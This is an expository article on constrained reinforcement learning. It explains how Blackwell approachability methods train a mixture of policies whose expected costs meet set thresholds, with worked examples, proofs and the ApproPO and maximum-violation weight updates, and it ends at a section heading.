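# Approachability for constrained reinforcement learning: satisfying cost constraints with a mixture of policies

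## Constrained decision problems and mixtures of policies

Constrained reinforcement learning studies agents that learn a task by trial and error while keeping certain costs below set limits. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent one number to optimise, but many tasks involve several. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) mentions power consumption and motor torque in robotics, computing budgets in strategy games, and safety, fuel efficiency and comfort in autonomous driving.

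One family of methods for such problems draws on approachability, a theory of repeated games that the mathematician David Blackwell began in 1956. These methods train a series of policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and then pick one at random each time the task starts. This random choice can keep every cost within its limit on average, even if each policy breaks some limit. The mixture's expected cost is an average of the policies' expected costs, so one policy can exceed a limit if others stay far enough below it.

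### The constrained problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a task that unfolds in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. One full run of the task is an episode, and its number of steps is the episode length L, or horizon. A policy π gives the probability of taking each available action in each state at each step. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on a single action.

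Suppose each step incurs d costs, where the i-th cost, gᵢ(s, a), is between 0 and 1. The total over an episode depends on chance, so the theory uses its expected value Cᵢ(π), which lies between 0 and L. A cost can measure risk. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to cross a small grid with rocks. One cost was 1 when the agent hit a rock and 0 otherwise. They capped its expected total at 0.2, which roughly limited the probability of a crash to 0.2 (they discounted later steps slightly).

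A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a threshold cᵢ for each cost and requires Cᵢ(π) ≤ cᵢ for all i from 1 to d. The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). The textbook form also has an objective, a further cost to minimise subject to these constraints. Approachability methods usually start from the feasibility problem of finding a policy, or a mixture of policies, that meets every threshold. They can also handle the objective by treating it as an extra constraint and searching by bisection for its lowest attainable threshold. Miryoosefi and Jin prove that this search multiplies the amount of data needed by only a logarithmic factor.

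Subtracting the thresholds from the costs gives the excess-cost vector u(π), with entries uᵢ(π) = Cᵢ(π) − cᵢ. A positive entry means that π violates the constraint, and a negative entry means that π satisfies it with slack.

### Two policies that each break a limit

Suppose two costs have thresholds (0.6, 0.5), policy A has expected costs (0.9, 0.1), and policy B has expected costs (0.2, 0.8). A exceeds the first threshold by 0.3, and B exceeds the second by 0.3. The smallest problem with these numbers has one state, one step and two actions, where A always takes one action and B always takes the other.

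A policy mixture is a rule that draws one policy at random before the episode begins and follows it to the end. Let w be the probability of drawing A. The expected costs of the mixture are then:

- first cost: 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w
- second cost: 0.1w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.7w

The first cost is at most 0.6 when w ≤ 4/7, and the second is at most 0.5 when w ≥ 3/7, so any weight from 3/7 to 4/7 meets both limits. An even draw (w = 1/2) gives costs of (0.55, 0.45), each 0.05 below its limit. This margin is called slack, and it affects what the theory can guarantee.

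The limits here hold on average over the draw. Once the agent has drawn A, the expected first cost of that episode is 0.9, and a later draw of B does not change it. This hardly matters for a fuel bill summed over a year of deliveries, but a CMDP of this kind is the wrong model for a limit that has to hold on every trip.

### Occupancy measures and Altman's linear programme

The same averaging holds in problems with many states and steps. We can show this with the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair. In an episodic problem, qₕ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. It is also the expected number of visits to that pair at step h, since the agent can visit the pair at most once per step.

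Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give the short proof that expected cost is linear in this quantity. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so one can treat each step separately. At step h the expected cost is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair times its cost. Adding up the steps gives

Cᵢ(π) = Σ qₕ(s, a) gᵢ(s, a), with the sum running over all h, s and a.

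The policy enters the right-hand side only through q. Now consider a mixture that draws policy πⱼ with probability wⱼ. Because the draw comes first, the probability of being at a given pair at step h is the weighted average of the members' probabilities. The mixture's occupancy measure is thus the weighted average of theirs, and by linearity

Cᵢ(mixture) = Σⱼ wⱼ Cᵢ(πⱼ).

Subtracting the thresholds, which are constants, gives the same rule for the excess-cost vectors. The argument does not require a small or simple environment, and the policies in the mixture could be large neural networks.

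It matters that the agent draws a policy only once per episode. Suppose an episode has two steps, policy A always turns left, and policy B always turns right. A single draw produces left-left or right-right. If the agent tossed a fair coin again at the second step, it would go left-right or right-left half the time, and the costs of A and B do not determine the costs of those routes.

Linearity is also what allowed Altman to reduce a CMDP with a known model to a linear programme, a problem of minimising a linear function under linear constraints. The trick is to search over occupancy measures instead of policies. In the episodic version that Efroni and colleagues set out, the unknowns are the numbers qₕ(s, a), and the programme minimises Σ qₕ(s, a) g₀(s, a), where g₀ is the objective cost, subject to these conditions:

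- Σ qₕ(s, a) gᵢ(s, a) ≤ cᵢ for every constraint i;
- at the first step, the total Σₐ q₁(s, a) equals the probability that an episode starts in s;
- at every later step, Σₐ qₕ(s, a) equals Σ P(s | s′, a′) qₕ₋₁(s′, a′), where the sum runs over the previous pairs (s′, a′) and P is the probability of moving from such a pair to s;
- no qₕ(s, a) is negative.

The middle two conditions express conservation of flow: the probability of being in a state equals the probability of having arrived there. They ensure that some policy really produces the numbers in q. To recover that policy, as Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*, explain, one divides: in state s at step h, take action a with probability qₕ(s, a) / Σ qₕ(s, b), summing over all actions b. (The same division can turn a mixture into a single randomised policy,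 at least when the states are few enough to list.)

In the one-step example, the programme has two unknowns, the probabilities of the two actions. They must sum to 1 and satisfy both cost limits, so each probability can take any value from 3/7 to 4/7.

Solving the problem with Altman's programme requires the transition probabilities and an unknown for every combination of state, action and step. Efroni and colleagues expect the computation to become prohibitive when the state space is large. A robot that acts on camera images, for example, has far too many states to list. Approachability methods need only a way to solve ordinary reinforcement learning problems with one cost at a time.

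### Why a single deterministic policy can fail

An ordinary finite MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, which can be found by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state. This procedure fails with constraints, because the right action in one state depends on how much cost the agent is likely to incur elsewhere.

A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and each can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its costs. Mixtures of these policies fill the convex hull of the points. The hull can overlap the allowed set even when every point lies outside it. In the example, the points are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), and the line between them crosses the allowed set from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5).

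Randomising can also improve the objective even when a deterministic policy is feasible. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the immediate step counts and the agent collects rewards instead of costs. In the right state the agent can only stay, and earns 1 on both of two reward scales. In the left state it can stay and earn 0 on both, or move right and earn 1 on the main scale but −1 on the other. The constraint is that the expected reward on the other scale must not be negative. If the agent starts on the left 75 percent of the time, always moving breaks the constraint, while always staying satisfies it with an expected main reward of 0.25. Staying with probability 2/3 also satisfies it and raises the expected main reward to 0.5. If the agent starts on the left only 60 percent of the time, the best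 probability of staying falls to 1/3, so the best policy in the left state depends on how often the agent starts there.

In both variants the best policy's cost exactly equals the threshold. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for a single constraint, assuming that every policy that is optimal without the constraint violates it. If an optimal policy had a cost below the threshold, mixing in a small enough share of an unconstrained optimum would raise the reward and still satisfy the constraint, so the original policy could not have been optimal. Deterministic policies can attain only finitely many cost values, and a threshold chosen for outside reasons will seldom equal one of them.

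*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes a proof that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists expect none. The proof turns a graph into an MDP, with vertices as states and edges as actions, and uses two constraints to force a deterministic policy to visit every other vertex exactly once before returning to its starting vertex. Finding such a tour is a classic hard problem. Feasibility is easier to decide when policies can be randomised, because it only requires checking whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. One reason given in the post for still wanting a deterministic policy is that a website that randomly decides what each customer sees will face questions about accountability and explanation.

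Constrained problems need little randomisation in principle. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a non-randomised one. For mixtures, *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that d + 1 deterministic policies are enough to match all d expected costs of any policy, in a class of models where the process eventually stops. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a sharper count for a problem with long-run average costs. If the constraints that bind at the optimum span r dimensions, r + 1 policies are enough, with a single random draw at the start. Approachability methods can produce much larger mixtures because they add a policy in every round.

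Mixing is still needed when the costs are combined into a single weighted cost. A weight vector θ gives each constraint a non-negative weight, which turns the many costs into one that an ordinary algorithm can minimise. In the example, B is the better policy when the first cost has the larger weight, and A is better when the second does. With equal weights of 1/2, A, B and every mixture of them have the same weighted cost of 0.5. An algorithm that minimises this cost may therefore return A or B, each of which breaks a limit. No fixed θ selects only the mixtures that satisfy the limits, so approachability methods repeatedly change the weights and keep the resulting policies.

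### Measuring violation

A method that runs for a finite time usually ends slightly outside the allowed set. Two common measures of this error are the maximum violation and the Euclidean distance to the allowed set. The maximum violation is the largest positive entry of the excess-cost vector, or zero if no entry is positive. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared positive entries.

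The table applies both to the example, and adds an invented policy C that breaks both limits.

| Policy | Expected costs | Excess-cost vector | Maximum violation | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | (0.2, 0.8) | (−0.4, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Even mixture of A and B | (0.55, 0.45) | (−0.05, −0.05) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.9, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.42 |

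The two measures agree for A and B, because each policy breaks only one limit, but they differ for C. The Euclidean distance is never smaller than the maximum violation and can be larger by a factor of up to √d. Mixing policies averages their costs but not necessarily their violations. Under either measure, a mixture's violation can be smaller than the average of its members' violations but never larger. For example, A and B each have a violation of 0.3, and their even mixture has none.

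Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization*, argue that the maximum violation is a more natural measure than Euclidean distance for CMDPs, where each threshold is a separate requirement. They give fairness as an example of a problem with many constraints, since a designer may want a policy to behave similarly across every pair of protected groups. With twenty groups, there are 190 pairs. If the policy exceeds the limit for each pair by 0.01, the maximum violation is 0.01, while the Euclidean distance is about 0.14.

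### Steps and rounds

The phrase "over time" has two meanings in this subject, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about safety. Within an episode, time runs over the L steps, and the costs of the steps add up to the episode's total. Across the run of an algorithm, time runs over T rounds. In each round the algorithm sets new weights and adds one policy to the mixture, and the excess-cost vectors of the rounds average. (Some authors write H for the episode length. Others, including Miryoosefi and colleagues, let episodes run on and discount later steps instead, and the averaging rule holds there too.)

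Suppose an algorithm alternates between A and B for 100 rounds. The excesses on the first cost are 0.3 in fifty rounds and −0.4 in the other fifty, so they sum to −5, and the second cost gives the same total. There is no violation under this signed sum, and the even mixture of the 100 policies meets both limits. Adding only the positive excesses, however, gives a total violation of 15 for each limit. Efroni and colleagues, whose agent plays one policy per episode, define both sums and describe the signed one as allowing "error cancellations". A bound on the positive sum implies a bound on the signed sum, but not the reverse.

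Approachability guarantees concern signed averages, in which one policy's slack can cancel another's constraint violation. They therefore guarantee safety for the final mixture, but not for the policies that the agent runs while it is learning. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, make the same criticism of the primal-dual algorithms common in this field, which also adjust constraint weights during learning.

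## Blackwell's approachability theorem and online learning

Approachability began as a question about games. In 1928, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which describes what a player can guarantee against any opponent when the payoff is a single number. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, asked what a player can guarantee when the payoff is a vector. A CMDP has the same form, since each policy produces a vector of excess costs and the aim is to get the average of these vectors into the allowed set.

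### A repeated game with vector payoffs

A learner and an opponent play for T rounds. In round t, the learner chooses xₜ without knowing the opponent's choice yₜ. Either choice may be a random mixture of basic actions. The outcome is a payoff vector u(xₜ, yₜ) with d entries, and the payoff of a mixture is the average of its actions' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. The learner sees the payoff before the next round.

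A closed, convex target set S is approachable if the learner has a strategy that drives the distance from the average payoff to S towards zero, whatever the opponent does. For constraints, S is the set of vectors with no positive entry.

When the payoff in each round is a single number, a typical target is a payoff of at most c. Suppose the learner could meet this target whenever the opponent announced its mixed choice in advance. By the minimax theorem, the learner then has a single mixed choice that meets the target against every opponent, so it does not need the announcement.

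This fails for vectors. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a small example. The learner picks x and the opponent picks y, both between 0 and 1, and the payoff is (x, y). The target is the diagonal, where x = y. A learner who knows y can reach the target by matching it, but a learner who doesn't know y cannot guarantee this, because the opponent can always pick a different number.

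If the game is repeated, the learner can solve the problem by copying the opponent's previous move in every round after the first. The sum of the x's and the sum of the y's then differ by x₁ − y_T, which is at most 1 in size, so the two averages differ by at most 1/T. The average payoff therefore approaches the diagonal, even though the payoff of any particular round may be far from it. Few games have such a simple strategy, but Blackwell found a strategy that works whenever the target can be approached.

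### The theorem and its half-space condition

Blackwell's theorem says that a closed convex set S is approachable exactly when, for every mixed choice y of the opponent, the learner has a response x with u(x, y) in S. As the diagonal game shows, this condition does not guarantee the learner a payoff in S in a single round, but it does let the learner make the average payoff converge to S.

An equivalent condition is more useful for building algorithms. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The half-space condition says that for every half-space containing S, the learner has a single choice that puts the payoff in that half-space whatever the opponent does. When S is the set of vectors with no positive entry, the half-spaces that matter are those of the form θ·u ≤ 0 with non-negative weights θ. The condition then becomes:

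for every θ ≥ 0 there is an x such that θ·u(x, y) ≤ 0 for all y.

In the diagonal game, x = 0 guarantees that x − y is at most zero, and x = 1 guarantees that y − x is at most zero, but no single x satisfies both inequalities for every y.

Abernethy and colleagues set out a proof that the two conditions are equivalent, using the minimax theorem. Suppose the learner has a response to every y, and take any half-space containing S. Each response puts the payoff in S and so in the half-space. Whether a payoff lies in the half-space depends only on a weighted sum of its coordinates, so the minimax theorem gives one x that works against every y. Now suppose that some y has no response. The payoffs the learner can obtain against this y form a convex set that does not meet S. A flat boundary separates the two sets, so the learner cannot reach the half-space on S's side while the opponent plays y.

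So the vector problem breaks up into games with one number each, one for every direction.

### The projection strategy

Blackwell's strategy uses the half-space condition once per round:

1. Compute the average payoff so far, ū.
2. If ū is in S, play anything.
3. Otherwise find the closest point p in S, and let v = ū − p.
4. Play the choice that the half-space condition provides for the direction v.

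If S is the set of vectors with no positive entry, the closest point to ū in S is ū with its positive entries set to zero, so v lists the current average violations. Policies A and B from the earlier example have excess-cost vectors (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.3). After one round of A, v is (0.3, 0). Only the first cost has nonzero weight, so the strategy plays B, and the average moves to (−0.05, −0.05).

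Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate approachability with temperature control. A heater always leaves the room too hot and a cooler always leaves it too cold, by an amount that depends on the weather. A controller therefore cannot keep the temperature within the desired band, but it can keep the average temperature there by cooling whenever the running average is above the band and heating whenever it is below.

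The distance shrinks for a geometric reason. Let dₜ be the distance from the average ūₜ to S after t rounds, and pₜ the closest point. The next average is t parts old average to one part new payoff, and its distance to S is at most its distance to pₜ. Expanding the square gives

(t + 1)² dₜ₊₁² ≤ t² dₜ² + 2t (ūₜ − pₜ)·(uₜ₊₁ − pₜ) + ‖uₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖².

The middle term is zero or negative, because the learner's choice puts the new payoff on S's side of the boundary through pₜ. The last term is at most some constant D², since the payoffs are bounded. The quantity t²dₜ² therefore grows by at most D² per round, and after T rounds

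d_T ≤ D/√T.

We can think of t·dₜ as the accumulated error. If every payoff pointed away from S, this error would grow in proportion to T. Here each new payoff is at worst at right angles to the error so far, so by Pythagoras the total grows only like √T, and dividing by T gives a rate of 1/√T. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound as 2B/√T, where B is the maximum length of a payoff vector.

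The inequality holds in every round, so it does not matter how the opponent adapts. It uses the expected payoff over the learner's random choices. Bernstein and Shimkin (2013), in *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms*, note that the average payoff actually received differs from the average expected payoff by an amount that also shrinks as 1/√T, with high probability.

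### Distance as a maximum over weights

Projection is only one way to choose the direction. Abernethy and colleagues showed that any good algorithm for online linear optimisation can do it instead. In that problem, an algorithm picks a vector θₜ from a fixed convex set in each round, then sees a vector uₜ and scores θₜ·uₜ. Its regret is the gap between its total score and that of the best fixed θ in hindsight:

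Regret = max_θ Σ θ·uₜ − Σ θₜ·uₜ.

Several standard algorithms, including online gradient ascent, keep the regret to order √T for any bounded sequence of vectors. Online gradient ascent takes a small step from θₜ in the direction of uₜ and, if this leaves the permitted set, moves to the nearest point in the set.

The connection comes from a formula for distance. A cone is a set that stays the same when its members are added together or multiplied by non-negative numbers. The set of vectors with no positive entry is a cone, which is one reason for subtracting the thresholds from the costs. For this cone, the Euclidean distance is

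distance(u, S) = max θ·u, over all θ ≥ 0 with length at most 1.

To see why, let p be the closest point to u in S, and split θ·u into θ·p + θ·(u − p). The first part is at most zero, because θ has no negative entry and p has no positive one. The second is at most the length of u − p, which is the distance. So no θ gives more than the distance, and the θ that points along u − p gives exactly that. For the invented policy C, with excesses (0.3, 0.3), the best θ is about (0.71, 0.71), and the maximum is 0.42, as in the earlier table. (For other cones, θ ranges over the vectors that satisfy θ·s ≤ 0 for every s in the cone.)

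Now let a low-regret algorithm choose θₜ in each round, and let the learner answer with an xₜ for which θₜ·u(xₜ, y) ≤ 0 for all y. Applying the distance formula to the average payoff gives

T × distance = max_θ Σ θ·uₜ = Σ θₜ·uₜ + Regret ≤ Regret,

because every term θₜ·uₜ is at most zero. Hence the distance is at most Regret/T, which is again of order 1/√T.

If the average payoff were far outside S, some fixed θ would have had a high total score, and a low-regret algorithm would have scored almost as much. But the learner's replies kept that algorithm's score at or below zero, so the average payoff cannot be far outside S.

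Abernethy and colleagues extend the method to convex sets that are not cones by embedding them in a cone with one more dimension. The bound then grows by a factor that depends on the size of the set. CMDPs with ordinary thresholds do not need this step.

An algorithm for approachability can also be converted into one with low regret. Bernstein and Shimkin describe a simple case due to Hart and Mas-Colell, in which the learner has a list of actions and each entry of the payoff vector records how much better one of those actions would have done than the action played. Regret is low when the average of these vectors has almost no positive part. Blackwell's strategy then becomes regret matching, which plays each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret so far. Li, Peng and Zhu (2020), in *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, run this rule separately in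 every state of an ordinary MDP. They seek an optimal policy for a single reward and do not deal with constraints.

Other problems belong to the same family. Abernethy and colleagues used their result to build the first efficient algorithm for calibrated forecasting, which requires, for example, that it rain on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Lee and colleagues added gradient equilibrium, in which the average gradient of a sequence of losses must go to zero. In constrained reinforcement learning, a designer can set the weights with an algorithm from the large literature on regret.

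The equivalence does not guarantee that a conversion preserves the best possible rate. For example, Dann and colleagues point out that Euclidean approachability gives regret of order √(TK) against the best of K actions, while the best algorithms achieve √(T log K). A follow-up, *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2024), studies when a conversion preserves the optimal rate. One source of the slower rate is the use of Euclidean distance, which can be replaced with another distance.

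### From Euclidean distance to maximum violation

The maximum violation is also a maximum over weights, but over a different set of them. Take non-negative weights that sum to at most one. If the largest positive entry of u is m, then θ·u cannot exceed m, since each entry is at most m and the weights add up to no more than one. Putting all the weight on the worst constraint gives exactly m. If no entry is positive, the best choice is θ = 0, which gives zero. Therefore

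maximum violation of u = max θ·u, over all θ ≥ 0 with θ₁ + … + θ_d ≤ 1.

For policy A, the maximum is 0.3, at θ = (1, 0). For the even mixture of A and B, it is zero, at θ = (0, 0). If the weights had to sum to exactly one, the formula would give the mixture's negated slack, −0.05, instead of its violation.

Only the regret changes in the rest of the argument. If an algorithm picks θₜ from this set and the learner keeps θₜ·uₜ at or below zero, the maximum violation of the average is still at most Regret/T. Dann and colleagues use an algorithm whose weights grow exponentially with each constraint's accumulated excess. To allow for weights that sum to less than one, it can assign the unused weight to a dummy constraint whose excess is always zero. With payoff entries between −1 and 1, the algorithm's regret is of order √(T log d), so the maximum violation is of order √(log d / T).

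The Euclidean version has a worse guarantee, of order √(d/T), because a vector with d entries of size 1 has length √d. In the earlier fairness example, with 190 constraints, √d is about 13.8 and √(log d) is about 2.3, so the Euclidean bound on the maximum violation is about six times larger, ignoring constants. In a CMDP the entries can be as large as the episode length L, so both bounds grow by a factor of L.

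The Euclidean bound does control a larger quantity, so a designer who cares about many small violations together may prefer it.

### A CMDP is a game against an opponent with one move

In a CMDP with fixed costs and fixed transition probabilities, the excess-cost vector u(π) depends only on the policy. The learner chooses a policy or a mixture of policies, and the opponent's only move is to do nothing.

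Blackwell's response condition then requires only that some mixture of policies meet every cost threshold, which is the assumption that the problem is feasible. A learner who knew such a mixture could win a single round by playing it. The theorem is useful here because it provides a strategy by which a learner can find a nearly feasible mixture without knowing one in advance.

If a feasible mixture exists, the learner can always satisfy the half-space condition by solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one cost. For any weights θ ≥ 0, the feasible mixture's weighted excess θ·u is at most zero. This number is an average over the policies in the mixture, so at least one of them has a weighted excess of at most zero. A best-response policy, which minimises the weighted cost over all policies, does at least as well. The average of the excess-cost vectors over T rounds is the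 excess-cost vector of an even mixture of the T policies, so the bounds above apply to that mixture.

Bernstein and Shimkin developed an approachability method that uses responses instead of projections, for games where responses are easy to compute and projections are hard. This method isn't useful in a CMDP, because the response would be the feasible mixture that the learner is looking for.

Mannor and Shimkin also observe that without an adversary, a single fixed randomised policy can reach any approachable set, so methods without steering, such as Altman's linear programme, may work too. The case for approachability in a CMDP is thus mainly computational. If the costs could change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, the learner would face a real adversary and need the full theorem.

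### Averages along one long run

In the first applications of approachability to Markov decision problems, the agent acts in one endless run and changes its policy as it goes, without episodes or a mixture produced at the end. The limits apply to the cost vector averaged over all steps so far, so mistakes made early in learning count, but their share of the average shrinks to zero.

This setting is harder than a repeated game because the state carries over from one step to the next, and a policy's effect on the average may take a long time to appear. Mannor and Shimkin build on earlier work by Shimkin and Shwartz, who used a reference state to divide the process into rounds. They assume that the process keeps returning to this state whatever the players do, and that the return times are not too variable. At each return, the agent finds the direction from the average reward vector to the target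 set and follows a policy suited to that direction until the next return. Each cycle then serves as one round in Blackwell's proof.

Mannor and Shimkin added learning for an agent that does not know the transition probabilities or rewards. The direction to the target can take infinitely many values, so one of their algorithms uses a finite grid of directions. It runs a separate reinforcement learning algorithm for each grid direction and follows the one whose direction is closest to the current direction to the target. With a fine enough grid, the average reward vector comes within any chosen distance ε of the target. The number of directions that guarantees this grows like (1/ε)ᵏ for k objectives, which quickly becomes impractical. Their other algorithm holds one direction fixed long enough to learn a good policy for it, but in its basic form it restarts learning whenever the direction changes.

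A coarse grid of directions may be enough in practice. In a simulated greenhouse with an adversarial climate, an algorithm using nine directions kept the average temperature and humidity at the edge of the target set, which no fixed policy could guarantee.

Their constrained example is a queue with room for nine messages, where a message arrives with probability 0.5 at each step. The agent chooses between a slow service rate of 0.5 and a fast one of 0.8, and earns 0.5 per step for each empty place. The average service rate must stay below a limit. The best reward is unknown at the start, so the algorithm estimates it during the run and moves the target set accordingly. With limits of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, the estimates settled at 4.02, 3.92 and 3.45. The estimates fall as the limit tightens, as they should, but these are single runs on a small problem.

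The same paper partly answers the objection that averages ignore what happens at each moment. One can add a cost that is 1 whenever the temperature leaves a safe range and 0 otherwise, and require its long-run average to be zero. The temperature then stays in the range except for a vanishing fraction of the time. This is weaker than never leaving the range, and it is possible only if some policy achieves a long-run average of zero.

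In large systems, the agent may rarely return to the reference state. Kalathil, Borkar and Jain (2014), in *Approachability in Stackelberg Stochastic Games with Vector Costs*, argue that waiting for these returns slows convergence and makes the costs fluctuate more. Their agent instead updates its policy at every step, but the game is more restrictive because the agent moves first and the opponent sees the move before replying. This restriction does not matter for CMDPs, because the game becomes an MDP with several costs when the opponent has only one action.

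Their strategy is Blackwell's, applied step by step: find the direction from the target set to the current average cost, and act according to a policy that is optimal for the cost in that direction. The difficulty is to show that this works when no policy runs for long. Kalathil and colleagues use the fact that the average changes more and more slowly, since step n moves it by only about 1/n. The state, by comparison, moves quickly, and the average responds to the long-run behaviour of the current policy. In the limit the average follows a smooth path x(t). If V is half the squared distance from x(t) to the target set, then Blackwell's condition gives

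dV/dt ≤ −2V, and so V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−2t).

The time t in this formula grows only like log n, so the exponential decay in t becomes a power-law decay in the number of steps n, with additional errors from noise. Their theorem guarantees convergence in the limit but gives no finite-run bound like 2B/√T.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, this strategy can be combined with a form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run cost of each action from experience. The estimates change faster than the average cost, so they can keep up with the slowly changing direction. The proof requires that every state remain reachable from every other under any fixed pair of strategies. This is a strong condition, which excludes, for example, a robot that can break down permanently. Episodic problems avoid this requirement because each episode starts afresh.

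## The algorithm, round by round

The algorithm based on the approachability argument alternates between setting weights on the constraints and solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Miryoosefi and colleagues call their version ApproPO (approachability-based policy optimisation). A later version by Dann and colleagues targets the maximum violation instead of Euclidean distance. The two versions differ mainly in how they update the weights.

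Both start with an environment in which the agent can train, d costs with their thresholds, a number of rounds T and a step size η. They then proceed as follows:

1. Choose initial weights θ₁ ≥ 0.
2. In round t, find a best-response policy πₜ by ordinary reinforcement learning, with reward −θₜ·g(s, a) at each step, where g(s, a) is the list of that step's d costs.
3. Estimate the expected total costs of πₜ and subtract the thresholds. Call the result ûₜ.
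4. Update the weights, shifting them towards the constraints that πₜ violates, to get θₜ₊₁.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T rounds are complete, then return the uniform mixture, which draws each of π₁, …, π_T with probability 1/T.

Any standard algorithm can carry out step 2, because the reward is a single number. Its expected total over an episode is −θₜ·C(π), so maximising it minimises the weighted cost. The algorithm can leave out the thresholds, since they would change every policy's total by the same amount. It also doesn't need to search over mixtures, because no mixture has a lower weighted cost than its best member.

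Step 4 takes little computation. The score θ·u is linear in θ, so its gradient with respect to θ is u, and the estimate of u from step 3 gives the direction of the update. In the experiments of Miryoosefi and colleagues, θ had 2 or 66 entries, while the policies were neural networks with 8,704 parameters. Nearly all the computing time goes into training the policies.

### The two oracles

The analysis treats steps 2 and 3 as oracles, which are subroutines assumed to solve a stated task up to a stated error.

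| Oracle | Input | Output | Assumed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | weights θ | a policy π | θ·C(π) is at most ε₀ above the lowest value that any policy achieves |
| Estimation | a policy π | an estimate of its d expected costs | the estimate is within ε₁ of C(π) |

ApproPO measures the estimation error by its Euclidean length, and Dann and colleagues' version measures it by its largest entry. Each measure matches the weights its algorithm permits, so an estimation error of ε₁ changes the weighted cost by at most ε₁.

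The simplest estimation oracle runs the policy for many episodes and averages the costs. This is impossible if the agent can learn only from a log of past behaviour. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, use the same loop in that setting. They train each policy on the logged data and then estimate each of its costs with a second regression on the same data.

### Two ways to update the weights

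ApproPO uses online gradient ascent:

θₜ₊₁ = Π(θₜ + η ûₜ).

Π projects onto the permitted weight vectors, which have non-negative entries and Euclidean length at most 1. For ordinary thresholds, it sets any negative entries to zero and then, if the vector is longer than 1, divides it by its length. The step size in the theory is η = 1/(G√T), where G is an upper bound on the length of ûₜ.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) still uses this kind of update. Its algorithm alternates policy updates with single gradient steps on the weight of a constraint, and outputs a mixture of all the intermediate policies.

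The version of Dann and colleagues, called the ℓ∞ version after the mathematical name for distance measured by the largest entry, uses exponential weights. It keeps a running total of the excess costs, Uₜ = û₁ + … + ûₜ, and sets the weight of constraint i to

θₜ₊₁,ᵢ = exp(η Uₜ,ᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(η Uₜ,ⱼ)), with the sum running over all d constraints.

The 1 in the denominator comes from the padding coordinate, the dummy constraint that lets the real weights sum to less than one. Its running total is always zero, so it contributes exp(0) = 1. The d + 1 weights sum to one, and step 2 uses only the first d. When every real constraint has built up a lot of slack, nearly all the weight moves to the padding coordinate.

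The exponential formula above gives the weights that exactly maximise η θ·Uₜ plus the entropy of the d + 1 weights, −Σ θᵢ log θᵢ, which is largest when the weights are equal. Without the entropy term, the algorithm would maximise the past score by putting all the weight on the constraint with the largest running total, and the weights could then jump from one constraint to another in every round. A larger η concentrates the weights more sharply on the worst constraints.

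| | ApproPO | ℓ∞ version |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted weights | non-negative, with length at most 1 | non-negative, with sum at most 1 |
| Distance it controls | Euclidean distance | maximum violation |
| Update | add η ûₜ, then project | exponentiate η Uₜ, then normalise |
| Weight of a constraint with much slack | exactly zero | small but positive |

The two updates also treat past slack differently. Suppose a constraint has had a slack of 0.4 in each of 100 rounds. Its running total is −40, and under the exponential update its weight stays low until later violations have cancelled most of that total. In ApproPO the weight stops at zero and rises as soon as a policy violates the constraint.

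In the pure feasibility problem, the padding coordinate doesn't affect which policies a perfect best-response oracle finds. The ratio of any two non-padding weights is exp(η(Uₜ,ᵢ − Uₜ,ⱼ)) with or without padding, so padding only multiplies these weights by the same positive number, which doesn't change which policy is best.

Padding matters more when there is also an objective to minimise. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, used the same formula to train classifiers under fairness constraints, multiplied by a bound B so that the weights can sum to anything up to B. Le and colleagues adapted this scheme to reinforcement learning. The policy minimises C₀(π) + θ·C(π), where C₀ is the objective, so the total size of θ determines how much the constraints count against the objective. With padding, this total can shrink when all the constraints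 have slack. (The update printed by Le and colleagues has a minus sign in the exponent, which would move weight away from violated constraints. The sign should be positive, as in the formula of Agarwal and colleagues.)

### Seven rounds with two policies

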